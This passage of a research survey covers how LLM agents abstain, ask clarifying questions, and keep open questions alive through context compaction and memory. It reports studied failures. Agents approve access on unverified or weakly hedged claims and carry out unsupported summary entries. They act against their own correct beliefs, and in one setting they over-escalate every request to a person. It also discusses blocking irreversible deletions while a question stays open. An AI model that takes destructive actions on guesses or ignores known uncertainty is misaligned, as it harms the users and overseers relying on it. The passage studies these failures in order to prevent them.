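Ordinary training can encourage guessing. If a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of success has a higher expected reward than stopping. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign a reward c between 0 and 1 to a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". If c is 0.4, the fallback has a higher expected reward than the guess.

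With standard training methods, this reward can produce a model that always stops. Once it almost never attempts a task, it has few successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead train the model to maximise:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

As the chance of success approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. The second term rewards the model for avoiding errors, whether by solving the problem or by stopping, and neither term requires anyone to label which problems are too hard.

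On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced a small model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Some of this caution carried over to AbstentionBench, where the model's F1 score for abstaining was 0.677 with the most cautious setting and 0.472 with a bolder one. A standard model of similar size scored 0.590. Although the method teaches a model to stop, it does not teach the model to work out what it should ask.

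Asking requires further training. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only prompted to ask either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to help. Li and colleagues therefore use separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking well. The reward for asking well depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of a model gives to the correct answer. This is close to measuring the information in the reply, but it doesn't measure whether the reply would change an action.

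Training can make agents ask questions much more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions in its test and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) also requires that users be able to answer the questions. An agent that asks a user for a database's internal identifier may have found a real gap but chosen the wrong source.

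Even a relevant question doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Sikes and Sreedharan had models infer all of a user's goals from an incomplete list and a plan the user expected. None asked questions unprompted, but the prompt had directly requested an answer. When the researchers had the models question a simulated user first, Gemma identified all the goals in 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%, but Qwen's score on planetary rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. The simulated user sometimes gave false information, and Qwen more often added goals the user didn't have.

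## Whether the record lasts and governs action

Suppose a user asks the database agent to move several services to a new server and then delete the old staging database. The agent records the question "Which database does the user mean?" and starts on the services. By the time it reaches the deletion, hundreds of steps later, the record may have failed in one of four ways:

- The question disappeared when a program shortened the agent's log.
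- The entry now reads "the user means A", although nobody has answered.
- The user has replied "B", but the question is still open.
- The entry is correct and still open, but the agent deletes A anyway.

### Questions that disappear from summaries

A long task can produce more text than a language model can process at once, so programs such as Claude Code and Codex use context compaction. When the log approaches the limit, a model summarises the work so far, and the program replaces the log with the summary. If the summary leaves out the question about the database, later calls to the model contain no sign that the request was ambiguous.

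*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules through repeated compaction. On average, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet two models with million-token context windows scored about the same on benchmarks whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. A benchmark can miss the loss of a rule if its score doesn't depend on that rule.

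*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested compaction on tasks that an agent reliably solved beforehand. When compaction kept only 10% of the log, the agent succeeded in 46.0% to 68.5% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

The instructions for writing a summary may not mention open questions. Codex's prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for progress, decisions, constraints, preferences, remaining steps and important data. A model could list an open question among the remaining steps, but it could also write "delete the old staging database" there and leave out the ambiguity.

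An agent can also keep the full log. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) save it to a file that the agent can search for words or patterns. After training, their agent correctly answered 95% to 97% of questions about long streams of records. Agents that relied on summaries or hid old tool results scored at most 21%. But the benchmark supplied the questions. Without that prompt, an agent would have no reason to search for the reply about the database unless it remembered asking.

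### A field for open items

*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records unfinished work in its own field. At each step, the agent writes a short state with five fields: completed work, open items, the next operation, whether the task requires an answer, and which tools it has already looked up. A small separate model selects passages from the original log that the agent may need for its next action.

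The "open" field holds obligations, such as a spreadsheet row to fill in or a customer's problem to fix. It doesn't list possible answers. The whole state is limited to 128 words and punctuation marks, so a long list of questions wouldn't fit.

In one task, the agent had to approve nine payment requests. A competing system's summary left out two, so its agent approved only seven. CarryOn kept the full list, and its agent approved all nine. Across three benchmarks and three models, CarryOn completed 75.7% of tasks on average, compared with 69.0% for the best competing system and 62.4% for agents that read the full log.

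Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Version | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 79.8 |
| Most recent passages in place of selected ones | 76.2 |
| No state | 66.1 |

The state clearly helped, but the test removed all five fields together, so it doesn't show how much the "open" field contributed. Doubling the state's size limit didn't help further; the score fell to 78.0%, a difference of only three tasks in a single run.

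### Reminders from a separate agent

Information can also stop affecting an agent's actions while it is still in the log. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for any case where information that should shape the next decision no longer does, whether or not the model can still read it. In one example, an airline customer claimed Gold status. A lookup showed the customer was a regular member, but the agent paid compensation based on the claim.

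Their remedy is a second agent that keeps notes and sends reminders. In the experiments, it did two things at every step:

1. It read the task, the last eight messages and its own notes, and updated the notes. These covered facts about the task, earlier attempts and their outcomes, and a private status that included open issues.
2. It sent the acting agent a short reminder or sent nothing.

The acting agent never sees the private status, so an open question recorded there can affect its behaviour only if the second agent turns it into a reminder.

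The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench consists of simulated customer-service conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the notes in every case:

| Acting model | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, with reminders | τ²-Bench, alone | τ²-Bench, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
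| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

Part of Sonnet's gain may come from a stronger model's advice. In a further test on τ²-Bench, Opus sent Sonnet reminders but kept no lasting notes. Sonnet completed 60.8% of the tasks, one task fewer than with the full system in the same test (61.2%). When Opus advised another copy of Opus, the advised copy completed only two more of Terminal-Bench's 85 tasks.

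Sonnet did less well, at 58.6%, when shown all the notes at every step. Requiring a reminder at every step gave 61.5%, so allowing the second agent to stay silent made no clear difference to this average. Wu and colleagues emphasise a different average, which gives equal weight to the airline, retail and telecom tasks and puts the full system 0.8 to 3.3 points ahead of the other versions. None of these versions removed only the private status, so the value of tracking open issues remains unclear.

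### Guesses that become facts

A summary can keep a subject but lose the doubt about it. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested this with clinical notes, which three models summarised for another clinician or rewrote for patients. The notes contained 9,184 phrases that a program had sorted into five levels of certainty, with cues such as "no evidence of", "probable", "possible", "unclear" and "rule out". A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" means that the patient still needs to be checked for pneumonia.

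Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the uncertain phrases into definite statements. An explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty didn't fully prevent these changes.

Casual expressions of doubt may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing video transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges and was less likely to remove formal ones. Neither study followed an agent's list of open questions through a long task.

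*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how an agent's decisions change when doubt is lost from its memory. In one scenario, a conversation mentions in passing that Alice has administrator access, which she later loses. Two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, extract facts from the conversation for an agent that controls access. When the conversation mentioned that Alice had lost access, both products stored this and the agent made no wrong approvals. When it didn't, both stored a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

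Kwon also gave five models the false claim directly, using different wordings. With "Alice's clearance is admin", all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. With "probably an admin", the rate was between 0% and 40%. "Reportedly an admin" offered almost no protection, since four models still approved 81%.

Attaching a warning to a confident statement was unreliable. A note that nobody had checked the record made no difference for two of the five models. Telling the agents to distrust the record stopped the wrong approvals, but they then passed every request to a person, even when the record was correct. Having the model that writes the memory preserve the speaker's doubt worked better. This reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently. These were small, constructed scenarios, and the rates depend on the mix of requests. For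 the database agent, the results suggest storing "Which database does the user mean?" rather than "The user means A (unverified)".

Summaries can also introduce claims that have no source. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed summaries from OpenClaw, an agent program whose summaries have a section for open tasks. In that section, 67.7% of entries had no support in the tool results or the previous summary. That figure is an upper bound, partly because the automatic checker was strict. The checker also didn't count the user's original request as a source, so it could reject an accurate restatement of it.

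The failed runs are stronger evidence of harm. In 29 of 35 failures, the agent went wrong by carrying out a specific summary entry. Tool results didn't support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. In one case, the user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

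Min and Chen's remedy, which deletes entries that have no source, raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But an open question may not have a source. For example, the server's listing shows A and B, and no tool result shows that the user's request is ambiguous. A program that used this rule might need an exception for open questions.

Checking sources also can't catch every false conclusion. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that individually plausible facts can together lead to an unsupported conclusion. The database agent might have good evidence that the user set up a staging database in March and that A dates from March, but this doesn't establish that the user means A. In the same study, models were inconsistent at rejecting unsupported memories, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid ones.

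### Records that change without evidence

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested whether models change their estimates of a user's opinions only when they should. The benchmark contains 2,400 scripted histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. After each conversation, a model estimates the user's opinions as numbers between −1 and 1. Some conversations introduce new evidence and others don't. The evidence sensitivity index (ESI) compares the two:

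ESI = share of estimates that change after new evidence − share that change without it

A model that changes its estimate only after new evidence can score up to 1. When a program also supplied relevant earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19.

The paper also reports a separate drift score, which hardly improved when the models received earlier conversations. But the published formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's real opinion. If the real opinion stays the same, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, however much its estimate drifted. The ESI doesn't have this problem.

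These results come from older models and concern users' opinions, not facts about a server. They still illustrate a risk for open-question records, since a model that re-estimates the answer after every conversation may change it without learning anything new.

### Answers that don't change the belief

An answer can reach the agent without changing what it believes. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that kept looking for a knife it had already seen, call this belief inertia. They collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which the agent's reasoning ignored the latest result. For each case, they added a yes-or-no question to the log, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They also subtracted the model's preference when it had no log, to remove the effect of the question's wording. They did this at three points:

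| When they asked | The agent's belief |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to undecided |
| After the action, but before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the result | Slightly better, but still wrong |

The agent had no strong belief until it acted. It then apparently expected a particular outcome and kept that expectation when the result contradicted it. A database agent could make the same mistake if it ran a backup command, expected it to work and overlooked the error message.

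When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the situation to the log, the agents corrected their beliefs and completed more tasks, so they could use the information once they had a correct description. The 100 cases don't show how often agents ignore a result, because the researchers selected cases in which this happened.

Their remedy has the agent write down the outcome it expected, compare this with the actual result, and update its belief. Success rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when they only changed the prompt, and by 10.4 points when they trained models to follow the procedure. With DeepSeek V3.2, the procedure completed 49.8% of household tasks, compared with 46.3% for repeated reflection, and used fewer reasoning tokens. As published, the procedure shows the model the result before it writes its expectation, so the expectation isn't a true prediction.

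Agent-BRACE made a similar mistake when it kept listing the contents of an empty shelf as "unknown". ClosureShift found the opposite error, in which some models reopened questions whose answers still held.

### Correct beliefs that don't guide the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how well a model's actions fit its beliefs. The belief–action gap is:

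R = max_a′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the action the agent chose, g(a) is the value the agent places on the result, and E is the average over the states it considers possible. The first term is the expected value of the best available action.

In the earlier example where the user means A with probability 0.7 and a backup makes mistakes reversible, the expected payoff is 6.4 for deleting A and 1.6 for deleting B. If the agent deletes B, the gap is 4.8. If it deletes A, the gap is zero even if the user meant B, because the action fits the agent's belief.

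Okcu and colleagues applied this measure to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a simulated grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, estimating the model's beliefs from its internal state and its values from its choices. The average gap was 0.467 when they made the model choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

However, the model's beliefs didn't become more precise. The value of learning the exact state rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the remaining uncertainty mattered more. That uncertainty could also make the gap look smaller, because averaging over more possible positions can bring the actions' expected values closer together. The estimate of the model's values was also weak, predicting 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves.

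Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at different points in its reasoning and made it choose an action. In half of the decisions, the preferred action no longer changed after the first 49% of the reasoning. Changes of preference rarely followed a corrected belief. The researchers asked the model six questions about the current state, and the correctness of an answer changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where the preferred action changed. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it.

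Text added to the model's reasoning was less likely to change its preference once the model strongly favoured an action. A sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct changed its preference every time when the action it would eventually take had a probability below 70%, but in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A reminder about an open question may therefore work better if the model reads it before it starts to reason.

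The experiment bears only indirectly on open questions because the model could see the whole grid and had no missing facts to record. In a closer example from Kwon's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved requests in 19 cases based on the claim that Alice was "reportedly" an administrator, even though its explanation mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of those cases.

### Blocking a step while its question is open

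Separate fields and reminders leave the final decision to the model. A program can instead block the delete command until the agent has an answer. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes a related check on what an agent may assert. The method stores each claim as an observation, a report from someone else or a hypothesis, and links it to its sources. A rule then determines whether those sources are enough for the agent to assert the claim, though passing the check doesn't establish that the claim is true.

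SQ-BCP and Omni-Decision normally block a plan or a final answer while important items are unresolved, but neither paper compares the same system with and without the block. The evidence for CarryOn's state and for the separate memory agent is more direct, although it doesn't isolate the effect of their records of open items.

As with a planner's preconditions, it is safer to require a positive entry, here one stating that the user has identified the database. Otherwise, losing the open question would allow the deletion. With that rule, the four failures would have different effects:

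| Failure | Effect on the delete command |
|---|---|
| The question disappears | The program blocks it because there is no answer |
| A guess becomes a fact | The program blocks it only if it also requires a link to the user's reply |
| The question stays open after the reply | The program blocks it unnecessarily until something updates the entry |
| The agent ignores the open question | The program blocks it |

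A program can check that the user sent a reply, but it may need a language model to interpret "the one the contractor set up". If the model wrongly takes this to mean A, the entry will still have a genuine source, and the program will allow the wrong deletion. The check also has to cover every way of deleting the database. If it covers only the delete command, the agent could still erase the disk that holds the data.
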